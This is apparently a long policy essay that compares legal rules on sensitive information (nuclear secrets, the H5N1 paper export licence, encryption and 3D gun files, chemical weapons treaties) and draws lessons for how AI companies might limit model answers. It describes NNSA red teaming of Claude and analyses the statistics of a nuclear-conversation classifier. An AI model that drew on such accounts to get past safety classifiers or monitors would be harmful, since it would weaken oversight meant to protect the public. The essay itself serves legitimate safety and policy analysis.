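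The policy still allows cleared staff to read and collect open publications on nuclear weapons, but they may not put together a collection of only those that contain secrets. They may cite a well-known book if the citation does not point to the classified part, but they may not annotate a copy to show which passage is right. In each case, the rule forbids them to add their own knowledge of which parts of the public text are true.

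Warren relied on the same idea in June 1979. He quoted *Knopf v. Colby*, in which an appeals court had distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by an official in a position to know, because readers discount the guess but would believe the official. So when the editors originally asked the Energy Department to check Morland's accuracy, they were asking for something they could not have found in a library.

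An AI model with no classified information in its training data cannot confirm a secret in this sense. If it agrees with a published claim, its agreement is about as informative as a well-read outsider's opinion. That may still be useful if the model can check the claim, for example by comparing several published accounts to find which one is physically consistent. The check helps a reader who cannot tell a sound account from a mistaken one, even though the model adds no new facts. Warren thought Morland's article would help a foreign government mainly in this way, by letting it avoid dead ends.

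An AI company could borrow the department's distinction by treating a request to report a claim differently from a request to confirm it. The model could tell a history student what *The Progressive* wanted to publish, why the government objected and how the case ended, but decline to assess whether the technical content was correct. This would be narrower than refusing to discuss the article, and the model could still answer nearly all historical and legal questions.

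It would still face a problem that the department warns its own staff about. An official who answers most questions and responds "no comment" to a few may reveal which few are sensitive. The department therefore recommends declining by subject, with a phrase such as "We do not comment on this type of information." A model that corrected wrong accounts but refused to discuss accurate ones would have the same problem. Declining by subject avoids this but means refusing more harmless questions. The department allows exceptions to its policy for safety, the environment and public health, and a company would probably need similar ones.

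### The four kinds of question under the nuclear rules

Why a reactor uses a moderator is an easy question under both rules. It concerns basic physics and civilian power, which are presumptively unclassified, and the answer is publicly available information under Part 810.

A model may also summarise any published paper under Part 810. Under the Act, however, publication does not free anyone to repeat Restricted Data, though nearly all published nuclear science is in areas that the government has released. Wide circulation counts as evidence against classifying new information, but it is not an exemption. A model cannot look up which papers contain Restricted Data because the department avoids identifying them.

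Both rules restrict synthesis more than the sources it draws on, so a company that used either as a guide could not let its model answer every question just because the parts of the answer are already on the internet.

Part 810 covers advice on the asker's own work, because training and consulting count as assistance under the rule. The rule makes some allowance for purpose. An American company advising an existing foreign power station on operational safety can often use a faster route, in which it notifies the department 45 days ahead and waits for approval. Teaching the station's staff to carry out a risk assessment can qualify. If the training covers redesigning the plant, the company needs specific authorisation from the Secretary. In a conversation with a model, a single follow-up question could move the discussion from risk assessment to redesign unnoticed.

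### Turning a government list into a classifier

A private company cannot easily apply a rule whose details are secret. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had worked with the department's national laboratories to develop a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign.

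NNSA staff first spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, deliberately trying to get dangerous output from them. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling conversations about weapons development from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level they could share with the company, so Anthropic's staff could build the filter without seeing the secrets it was meant to protect. One drawback is that outsiders cannot see the list and judge whether it separates the two kinds of conversation correctly.

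Testing the classifier raised a similar difficulty, because the NNSA could not share some of its information with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share user conversations with the NNSA. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

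The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' report on the launch, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, at first described the remaining 5.2 per cent as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful. They were harmful conversations that the classifier had missed, and Axios later corrected the report.

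Anthropic had already deployed the classifier as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. The company reported that it caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier also wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless because it had more context. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but its announcement gives no error rates for that traffic.

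### What the test figures can support

The published percentages imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning and 27 per cent were benign. There were no false positives, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. These misses were 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, and dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73.

Anthropic mentions only "hundreds" of prompts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 benign. Because prompts come in whole numbers, the smallest total above 300 that fits both percentages after rounding is between 312 and 320, with 12 misses and 79 to 91 benign prompts. These counts are inferences, but they agree with the caption to Anthropic's chart, which describes all of the benign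 prompts and almost 95 per cent of the concerning ones as correctly labelled.

The classifier flagged none of about 80 benign prompts, which by the usual statistical standard is consistent with any false positive rate up to nearly 4 per cent. If the true rate were 3.7 per cent, the chance of labelling 80 prompts in a row correctly would be 0.963 to the power of 80, or about 5 per cent. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty prompts are too few to support that, and the false alarms over Middle East news show that the real rate is above zero.

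The difference between zero and 4 per cent matters a great deal because concerning conversations are rare. Suppose that Claude's users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are concerning. (This proportion is only an assumption for the example.) A classifier that detects 94.8 per cent would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of harmless conversations it flags along with them depends on the false positive rate:

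| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning | Benign test prompts, all labelled correctly, needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 1 in 390 | about 80 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 | about 30,000 |

The classifier may well belong in one of the lower rows, but Anthropic's test was too small to show it. The mix of prompts also makes the results look better than they would in use. In a test where 73 per cent of prompts are concerning, nearly 99 per cent of the prompts flagged by even a classifier with a 3.7 per cent false positive rate would be concerning. If only one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, about 0.25 per cent of the conversations the same classifier flagged would be.

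These calculations also assume that the benign test prompts resemble real benign conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that the match was imperfect, because the synthetic prompts were clear examples and real traffic was more complex. The announcement also does not make clear whether the final figures come from new prompts or from ones the company had already used to refine the classifier. If it reused prompts, the figures would probably be too favourable.

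A high false positive rate does less damage if a flag only leads to a second check. If the summarising system cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept all the real cases, the 37,000 harmless conversations in the first row would fall to 370, and about one in five of the remaining flags would be concerning. A company that immediately blocked every flagged answer would refuse all 37,000. The classifier could therefore be good enough for monitoring but unsuitable for deciding on its own which questions to refuse.

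### Whether there is anything to protect

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier is needed. Matthew Gault (2025) reported on the dispute for Wired in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them, and the classifier guards against something that could not have happened.

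Anthropic had argued in its August announcement that, as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether the models can give users dangerous technical knowledge, and that a company needs tools to monitor this risk as well as assess it. This argument is mainly about future models. The announcement does not report how much help, if any, the NNSA's staff got from Claude during their year of testing, which would be the most relevant evidence on Khlaaf's objection.

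Her point is strongest against the idea that a model might leak a classified document, and weaker against the idea that it might piece together secrets from unclassified information. Morland had no clearance, and government experts still concluded that he had arrived at Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson likewise worry about AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research. The Progressive case does not show whether current models can do this for nuclear weapons.

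Khlaaf's objection also affects how many false alarms are acceptable. If she is right, none are, because the classifier has no benefit to outweigh them. Some would be acceptable if Anthropic is right, but the company would need a far larger set of harmless prompts to estimate how many the classifier produces. The NNSA's list at least gave it a starting point. Developers of biology classifiers have no equivalent, because US law has no biological counterpart to Restricted Data.

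## The Dutch export licence for the H5N1 bird flu papers

Governments have no law written for biology papers that worry them, so in 2012 the Dutch government used export control. It required Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus MC university hospital in Rotterdam, to get a licence before sending a bird flu manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He got the licence and *Science* published the paper, but Erasmus MC went to court over whether he had needed one. The answer depended on two European exemptions for scientific information.

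### The request for redaction

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of those with recorded infections. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals, which suggested it might one day cause a human pandemic. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had submitted similar results to *Nature*. The US government had funded both projects.

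In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit details that would help someone repeat the work. The US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research. Some authorised researchers would still have received the full details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

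Nobody found a workable way in time to share the full papers only with scientists who needed them. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told a congressman in April 2012 that officials had run into serious legal and procedural obstacles, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service. Redaction could also have caused its own export problem, because under BIS's current reading of the EAR, sending the withheld details to flu laboratories abroad might require licences.

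The Dutch government allowed one restricted release, for a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012. The terms appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), the record of a debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The researchers could share the information with 19 people, listed in the licence by name and position. They had to take back whatever they handed out, and a Dutch official supervised. These conditions can work for one meeting, but they would be hard to maintain for laboratories that monitor flu all year round.

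The experts in Geneva favoured full publication and did not think redaction was viable. They discussed a permanent system of selective access, but thought it would need time and wider consultation. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, and one Dutch MP complained that the panel had too many virologists and hardly any security specialists.

The NSABB reversed its advice on 30 March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more from the researchers. It still thought someone could misuse the work, but now judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's paper, subject to some clarifications. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, the most detailed legal commentary on the case, Charatsis infers that the revisions were modest. If so, the same experts reached opposite conclusions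 about much the same text within four months.

### How a manuscript became an export

Dutch officials had few legal ways to intervene. The laboratory had a permit for genetic modification, but the health minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2012) that the officials who issued it had considered only safety for people and the environment, not whether the results should be published. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block publication outright, and export control was their only tool for assessing the manuscript's risks.

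The EU's dual-use regulation at the time (428/2009) listed the virus and controlled the related technology. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for licences, told parliament in March 2012 that publishing in *Science* was therefore an export from the EU. He provisionally took the same view of European journals, because they also have readers outside Europe, but after consulting German and British colleagues he acknowledged that opinions differed. An MP pointed out that by this reasoning a scientist would need a licence to publish in the local paper in Barneveld, a small Dutch town. Bleker replied that the government could not hope to control every scientific publication this way, and that this case arose because H5N1 was on the list.

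The usual checks on recipient and end use work poorly for a journal article because anyone may read it. The Dutch authorities treated the author as the exporter, because he could still withdraw the paper, and accepted publication as the end use. Charatsis points out that an editor who forwards a manuscript to peer reviewers outside the EU may be making additional exports.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, saying he did not want to set a precedent. A ministry spokeswoman warned that publishing without one could bring up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He applied under protest on 24 April, and the government granted the licence three days later. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had considered the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's acceptance of it.

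### What the district court decided

Erasmus MC argued that the manuscript qualified for two exemptions in the regulation's annex, either of which would have been enough. The first covers "basic scientific research", which is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The second covers technology "in the public domain", which means it is available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", a phrase that also appears in the EAR.

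On the first exemption, Fouchier said he wanted to understand the genetic principles of airborne transmission. The Foreign Ministry accepted that the overall objective might be fundamental, but said the individual stages of the work had practical objectives. On the second, Fouchier argued that he had used methods and findings already in the literature. The ministry replied that his results were still new, and that the journals' willingness to publish them showed this.

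The district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry on both points in September 2013. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court found that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. It also said that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic. The court rejected the public-domain argument because the team had made choices that led to new results, even though its methods were familiar.

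The court accepted that licensing could harm science by delaying papers or restricting access to the most sensitive findings, but gave priority to monitoring proliferation. It dismissed the objection that no other EU country would have required a licence, calling it hypothetical.

The ruling on basic research is hard to apply to other cases. Most experiments are meant to make something happen, so a court that looks at each stage separately can nearly always find a practical goal. The definition refers to the work's primary direction, which seems to require judging the project as a whole. Researchers also have good reason to emphasise practical benefits. Fouchier described his study as basic science, but also said it would help with flu surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. The court did not rely on those benefits, but researchers who justify risky work by its usefulness will find it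 harder to claim that the work has no practical aim.

The definition's origin is part of the problem. Charatsis traces it to the OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments use to measure research spending. The manual also recognises "oriented" basic research, which scientists do expecting it to help solve current or future problems. Fouchier's project could fit that description, but the EU regulation does not mention the category. A scientist who misclassifies a borderline project under export law may face prosecution, while the same mistake in spending statistics does little harm.

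Charatsis concludes that both flu manuscripts would have passed the US test for fundamental research, a test that also covers applied work. He also sees a weakness in the US approach, because a university may make a dangerous discovery without having accepted any restriction on publishing it.

### An appeal that left the question open

The Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 without deciding whether the exemptions applied. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so winning could not have improved his position. He had suffered no damage apart from legal costs, and the court held that he could not seek a ruling just because it might matter in future cases. It concluded that the ministry should not have accepted his original administrative appeal and the district court should not have heard the case.

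The outcome makes the licensing requirement difficult to challenge, because a scientist who receives an unconditional licence has nothing to appeal. Another test case would probably need a refusal, a licence with conditions, or someone willing to publish without permission and risk prosecution. According to Arms Control Law, the Dutch government believed the proceedings had vindicated its approach. That overstates the result, because the only judgment in its favour on the exemptions no longer stands. Van der Bruggen (2015) said in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the legal basis for licensing such publications was still unclear.

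### Censorship or an ordinary licence

Fouchier called the requirement censorship. Other virologists worried more about the number of papers it could affect. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information about pathogens on the EU list. It warned the European Commission that screening them could delay findings that matter in an outbreak, and offered to advise officials. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, said that export licences were meant for tangible, listed items and that applying them to a manuscript was a big departure. EU law already covered intangible technology, so his objection is stronger as a criticism of the policy than as a reading of the law.

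Fouchier also thought the list made little sense. He noted that it omitted H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people in China that year, so the ruling would not affect his planned H7N9 research. With a list, researchers know in advance what is controlled, but officials have to update it as new dangers appear.

The officials based their case on international obligations. In a letter, the health minister cited the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims particularly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The Netherlands had also joined the Australia Group, whose controls it applies through the EU regulation. None of these obligations exempts universities, and the regulation applies to academic and industrial exporters alike. The minister also called scientific freedom a pillar of civilisation and said that the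 same treaties protect peaceful uses of knowledge.

A licence requirement still allows publication if the licence is granted, and in this case it delayed publication by days once Fouchier applied. But he could not have known that beforehand, and the threat of prison would be a serious worry for a less prominent researcher. The quick decision is also weak evidence of how the system would handle 100 manuscripts a year, because thirty international experts had just met to discuss this one and the NSABB had already reviewed it twice.

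### The rules since then

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the 2009 regulation in September 2021. It keeps both exemptions, with the same definitions, and also keeps one for the minimum information needed in a patent application. Its preamble states that universities face particular difficulties with export control, and the European Commission issued compliance guidance for research organisations that month. Neither the regulation nor the guidance settles whether an experiment on a listed virus can have a practical goal and still be basic research.

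US policy has instead focused on which experiments the government will fund. When researchers proposed the two flu studies, the National Institutes of Health had no review specifically for dual-use risks. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the White House issued a policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting to reconsider the papers. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for certain experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

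In May 2024 the White House science office combined its separate policies into one, to take effect a year later. Researchers and their institutions would have to identify risky projects, and the funding agency would have to approve a plan for managing the risks. The funding department would carry out an additional review of work that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and paused such funding elsewhere until they did.

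Both the 2024 policy and the 2025 order assess an experiment by what it could reasonably be expected to produce. The expected result is a better guide to danger than the researcher's motive, because someone acting only out of curiosity can still create a dangerous pathogen. But it is harder to judge, and reviewers need to see the proposal before the work begins.

### Basic research as a test for a model's answers

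The basic-research test works best for questions about textbook principles. A student who asks why flu vaccines need regular updating wants to understand how viruses evolve, and the answer is already in the public domain.

A single published paper is also an easy case, but only because of the public-domain exemption. Fouchier's paper is free to read online, so a model may summarise it under EU law even if the research had a practical goal. The Dutch licence concerned the short period before publication, when the information was not yet public. An AI company that applied only the basic-research test might refuse to discuss a paper that anyone can download.

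The district court's reasoning is most restrictive when a model synthesizes many sources. The court held that Fouchier's results were not in the public domain, even though the methods were familiar, because his team's choices had led to something new. If a model combines published findings into a new conclusion, its answer could fall outside the public domain exemption for the same reason. Whether the answer counts as basic research would then depend on why the user wanted it. The court would not let even professional scientists decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, so an AI company has even less reason to rely on a stranger's description of their own purpose.

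People who ask for advice on their own work nearly always have a practical aim. A student whose yeast won't grow wants to fix the problem, so the question fails the basic-research test even though answering it would endanger nobody. Export law avoids this absurd result because baker's yeast is not on the control list. A company that adopted the exemption without the list would refuse the yeast question but answer one about a dangerous virus if it were asked purely out of curiosity.

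## Encryption code and printable gun files

Once *Science* had printed Fouchier's paper, anyone could pass it on without a licence. But under section 734.7 of the EAR, the American rule on published information, publication alone does not exempt encryption software (paragraph (b)) or files for making guns (paragraph (c)). In both cases the government was more worried about what a machine would do with the code than about what a reader might learn from it. A computer can run an encryption program to hide messages, and a 3D printer can use the right file to make a gun.

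### One encryption method in three forms

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper with equations and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Later he wrote English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of the three. According to Judge Betty Fletcher's appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that he needed one for all of them. After he sued, it said that he could publish the paper without a licence but that it still controlled the code and the instructions.

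The version of Snuffle that Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything, because he had left out an essential component, a hash function, which the export rules did not control. He did this partly to make the political point that anyone could build a controlled encryption system around a component that was free to export.

In 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Its new rules denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published information, fundamental research and teaching. People could export printed encryption source code without a licence, but they needed one to export the same code on a floppy disk. The government reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. An official told the court in a declaration that the National Security Agency wanted controls on encryption software "solely on the basis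 of what it does", regardless of any ideas it might express.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, ran into the same distinction when he wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 officials told him the rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

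### Code as speech

The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. The government had argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a how-to manual, could control a computer without telling the user anything. Judge Fletcher replied that a computer cannot use source code until another program translates it into object code, which the machine can run. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

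The licensing rule was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court held it unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no review by a judge. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code.

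The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code. He was probably right about most users, but Bernstein had submitted extensive evidence that cryptographers used code to exchange ideas, and the government had offered nothing to rebut it.

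The ruling never became binding precedent. The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit went further in 2000, when Chief Judge Boyce Martin held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Martin added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. He sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licensing rule was valid, because the rule had just changed.

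In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed the export of publicly available encryption source code without a licence, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The government thus relaxed the control before either appeals court could give a final ruling on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024), published encryption software in the controlled category is still subject to the EAR unless it is publicly available object code (the compiled program) and the matching source code meets conditions set out elsewhere in the regulations.

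### The gun files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department demanded that the company take them down, because under the ITAR, putting technical data online where foreigners can get it is an export that needs authorisation. The company sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish.

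A group of states then sued to stop the release. According to the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, the court found that the administration had given no reason for abandoning its earlier view that the files were dangerous. The Texas Tribune's *Trump administration sets into motion return of online 3D gun blueprints* (2020) reports that the authorities had blocked the files from the internet twice by January 2020.

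The administration was also transferring most non-automatic firearms from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. Under the EAR's ordinary rule, anyone could then have removed a gun file from export controls by posting it online. In 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed keeping that rule. Many commenters objected, and BIS reversed its position in its final rule, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020).

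The new paragraph (c) applies only to files for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the central part that US law treats as a firearm. It covers these files only if they have been posted on the internet and are ready to insert into a machine that can make the object. BIS described such files as "functional in nature" and argued that restricting them did not violate the First Amendment. It did not restrict books, magazines or library collections. Americans could still discuss the files, or even mail them to one another on a disk, as long as they did not release them to a foreign person.

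Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia argued that the move to Commerce "would effectively deregulate" the files, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*. In March 2020 they won an injunction that kept the files under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit overturned it in April 2021, and control passed to Commerce the next month.

BIS's guidance makes paragraph (c) somewhat broader than it looks. BIS explained in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (Federal Register, 2021) that a file also needs a licence if software can make it machine-ready with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation" from the operator. Otherwise a publisher could avoid the rule by leaving out one trivial step.

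### Explanations and working products

Under both exceptions, a published explanation is more likely to be exempt from export controls than a published finished product. Bernstein could publish his equations before he could publish his code, and a library can lend a book on gunmaking that contains much the same knowledge as a controlled file. But the rules do not neatly separate text for people from text for machines. Junger's printed chapter had the same words as its electronic copy, but someone would have had to type or scan the printed code before a computer could use it.

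The rules therefore depend partly on how much work it takes to turn the published material into a working object. That makes them closer to a measure of uplift than the ordinary publication test is. But officials did not apply this idea consistently. The State Department kept controlling Bernstein's English instructions, even though no computer of the time could have run them. Fletcher thought the instructions had, if anything, a stronger claim to protection than the code.

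An AI company could apply this distinction by having its model explain how encryption works or why the Liberator caused a lawsuit, but decline to generate a gun file that a printer can use. If a published paper came with such a file, the model could summarise the paper without reproducing the file. The company would have to decide for itself which chemical or biological files to treat this way, because section 734.7 makes exceptions only for encryption and guns.

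The distinction works badly as a general limit on answers about weapons. It rightly allows a textbook explanation, but it also allows a prose synthesis of fifty papers, which the Energy Department's rules on nuclear assistance might restrict. It allows advice to the student whose yeast will not grow, because nobody can load advice into a machine, but for the same reason it would allow advice to someone whose attempt at a weapon has failed. A rule that restricts only products also leaves out know-how, which was the Defense Science Board panel's main concern.

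AI agents, models that can take actions such as writing and running programs, make the distinction less clear. Fletcher anticipated part of the problem in 1999, when she wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands and that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech because of its function. An agent can now turn a precise English description into a working program, so Bernstein's instructions would be almost as functional today as his code. Read literally, BIS's guidance might even cover a detailed written description that a model could convert into a gun file with little help, though BIS probably did not intend that.

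A company usually cannot see what a user does with an answer, but it can see what its own AI agent does. The company could let the agent discuss a subject freely while restricting the files it produces and the equipment it operates. Laboratory instructions are still quite different from a printable gun file, at least where a person has to carry out the steps by hand. Instructions sent straight to an automated laboratory would be much closer to one.

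### Copies that were already online

Some commenters told BIS that information about making guns was already too widespread to control in practice. The Liberator files had been online, on and off, since 2013, and copies are easy to keep and share. Everytown reported that criminals had begun to obtain such files. Everytown was arguing for stricter control, but this also suggests that years of restrictions had not kept the files from the people who most worried the government.

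BIS accepted that information on producing firearms was "often widely available", but replied that the harm came from how easily people could distribute the files online without being traced. The argument assumes that someone who has to find a surviving copy, check that it is complete and get it to work is less likely to succeed than someone who clicks on a link. That seems plausible for a curious or impulsive person, but less so for a determined one. BIS gave no estimate in its reply of how many people the rule would stop.

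Defense Distributed's website shows that a file can stay online without being equally easy for everyone to get. According to Judge Krause in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the company began publishing again in 2020 but now screens visitors. It excludes people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

Friction also matters for AI models. A refusal probably achieves more when the user wants a new file or a faulty one repaired than when a quick search would find a finished version.

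### The First Amendment and model answers

In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not purely functional code, so a court has to look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company had not explained what its files did and had turned down a chance to add this information, so the court did not decide whether the gun files were speech.

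In its petition to the Supreme Court, the company asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). In September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026).

Krause cited an earlier case that treated a book about mushrooms as expression but an aeronautical chart as a product, more like a compass. She also quoted the legal scholar Robert Post, who argues that navigation charts invite people to depend on them. This comparison may matter for chatbots, though that is speculative because her case was about gun files. A model's general account of a subject looks more like the mushroom book, while tailored instructions that a user follows without understanding them may be closer to the chart.

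Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models write. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably does when a person uses the model to speak, but probably does not protect a model's weights. They cite Peter Salib, who argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, and Eugene Volokh, who emphasises the rights of listeners. Their argument about weights relies partly on a misreading of *Bernstein*. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect, but the court left that question open.

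Mark and Scher also think the government could lawfully require approval before a company releases a model or offers access to it, provided the process had enough safeguards. The licensing rule in Bernstein's case failed because it lacked them. The First Amendment does not require similar safeguards in a company's own refusal policy, so a company can refuse to produce a gun file or answer a biology question without published criteria, a deadline or an appeal to a judge.

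## Rules that turn on the recipient or the purpose

New Jersey's ban on sharing printable gun files makes an exception for licensed and registered gun manufacturers. Similarly, under several laws on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whether someone may supply a chemical or an explanation depends on who receives it or what it is for.

### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended purpose. Under Article II, available on the website of the OPCW, the international organisation that carries out the treaty, every toxic chemical and every ingredient for making one counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose. This applies whether or not the treaty lists the chemical. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses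 that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. Defining weapons by purpose in this way is called the general purpose criterion. It also applies to the Biological Weapons Convention, according to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, a page from a United Nations disaster-risk site.

Chemistry needs a test of this kind because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. According to the OPCW's 2000 fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, some of the chemicals that armies used in the First World War are also key ingredients in commercial products. Banning them outright would have hindered legitimate industry, while banning only finished shells and bombs would have let a government store the chemical and the shell separately. Because the treaty relies on purpose, police may use tear gas to control a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

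A purpose test also covers unlisted substances. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, which exist to help inspectors, but OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* reports that it has recently been used as a weapon. By contrast, the European list that applied to Fouchier's H5N1 paper did not cover H7N9.

Since anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, the treaty also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's treaty authority, describes this as an objective check that protects against abuse of the intent test. For example, an inspector can check whether a company that says it makes dyes has the right chemicals for dye-making, in roughly the right amounts, without knowing the company's intentions.

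### Help that involves no controlled item

Part 744 of the EAR sets catch-all controls on items sent to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, according to an older copy in Chan Robles' *Title 15*. These controls do not cover published information. However, Section 744.6, which separately bans support for weapons proliferation, can still apply to someone who uses published information to help a weapons programme, because it restricts what Americans do as well as what they send.

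As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars "US persons", including American citizens and companies, from supporting the design, production or maintenance of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. The ban on supporting nuclear explosives exempts work in certain listed countries. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work. An American consultant who knowingly fixed a production problem at a foreign weapons plant could therefore break the rule even if they used only information from a public library.

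The rule used to be narrower. The 2019 wording, reproduced by LegalFix, covered services that the person knew would "directly assist" chemical or biological weapons. BIS rewrote the section in January 2021 to implement a 2018 statute, and the current text also lists activities such as financing, transport and negotiation. It explicitly excludes published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on advanced chipmaking in China and certain other countries, but has no such exclusion for the weapons ban. No licence exceptions apply to that ban, and BIS will deny an application if the support would make a material contribution to the weapons.

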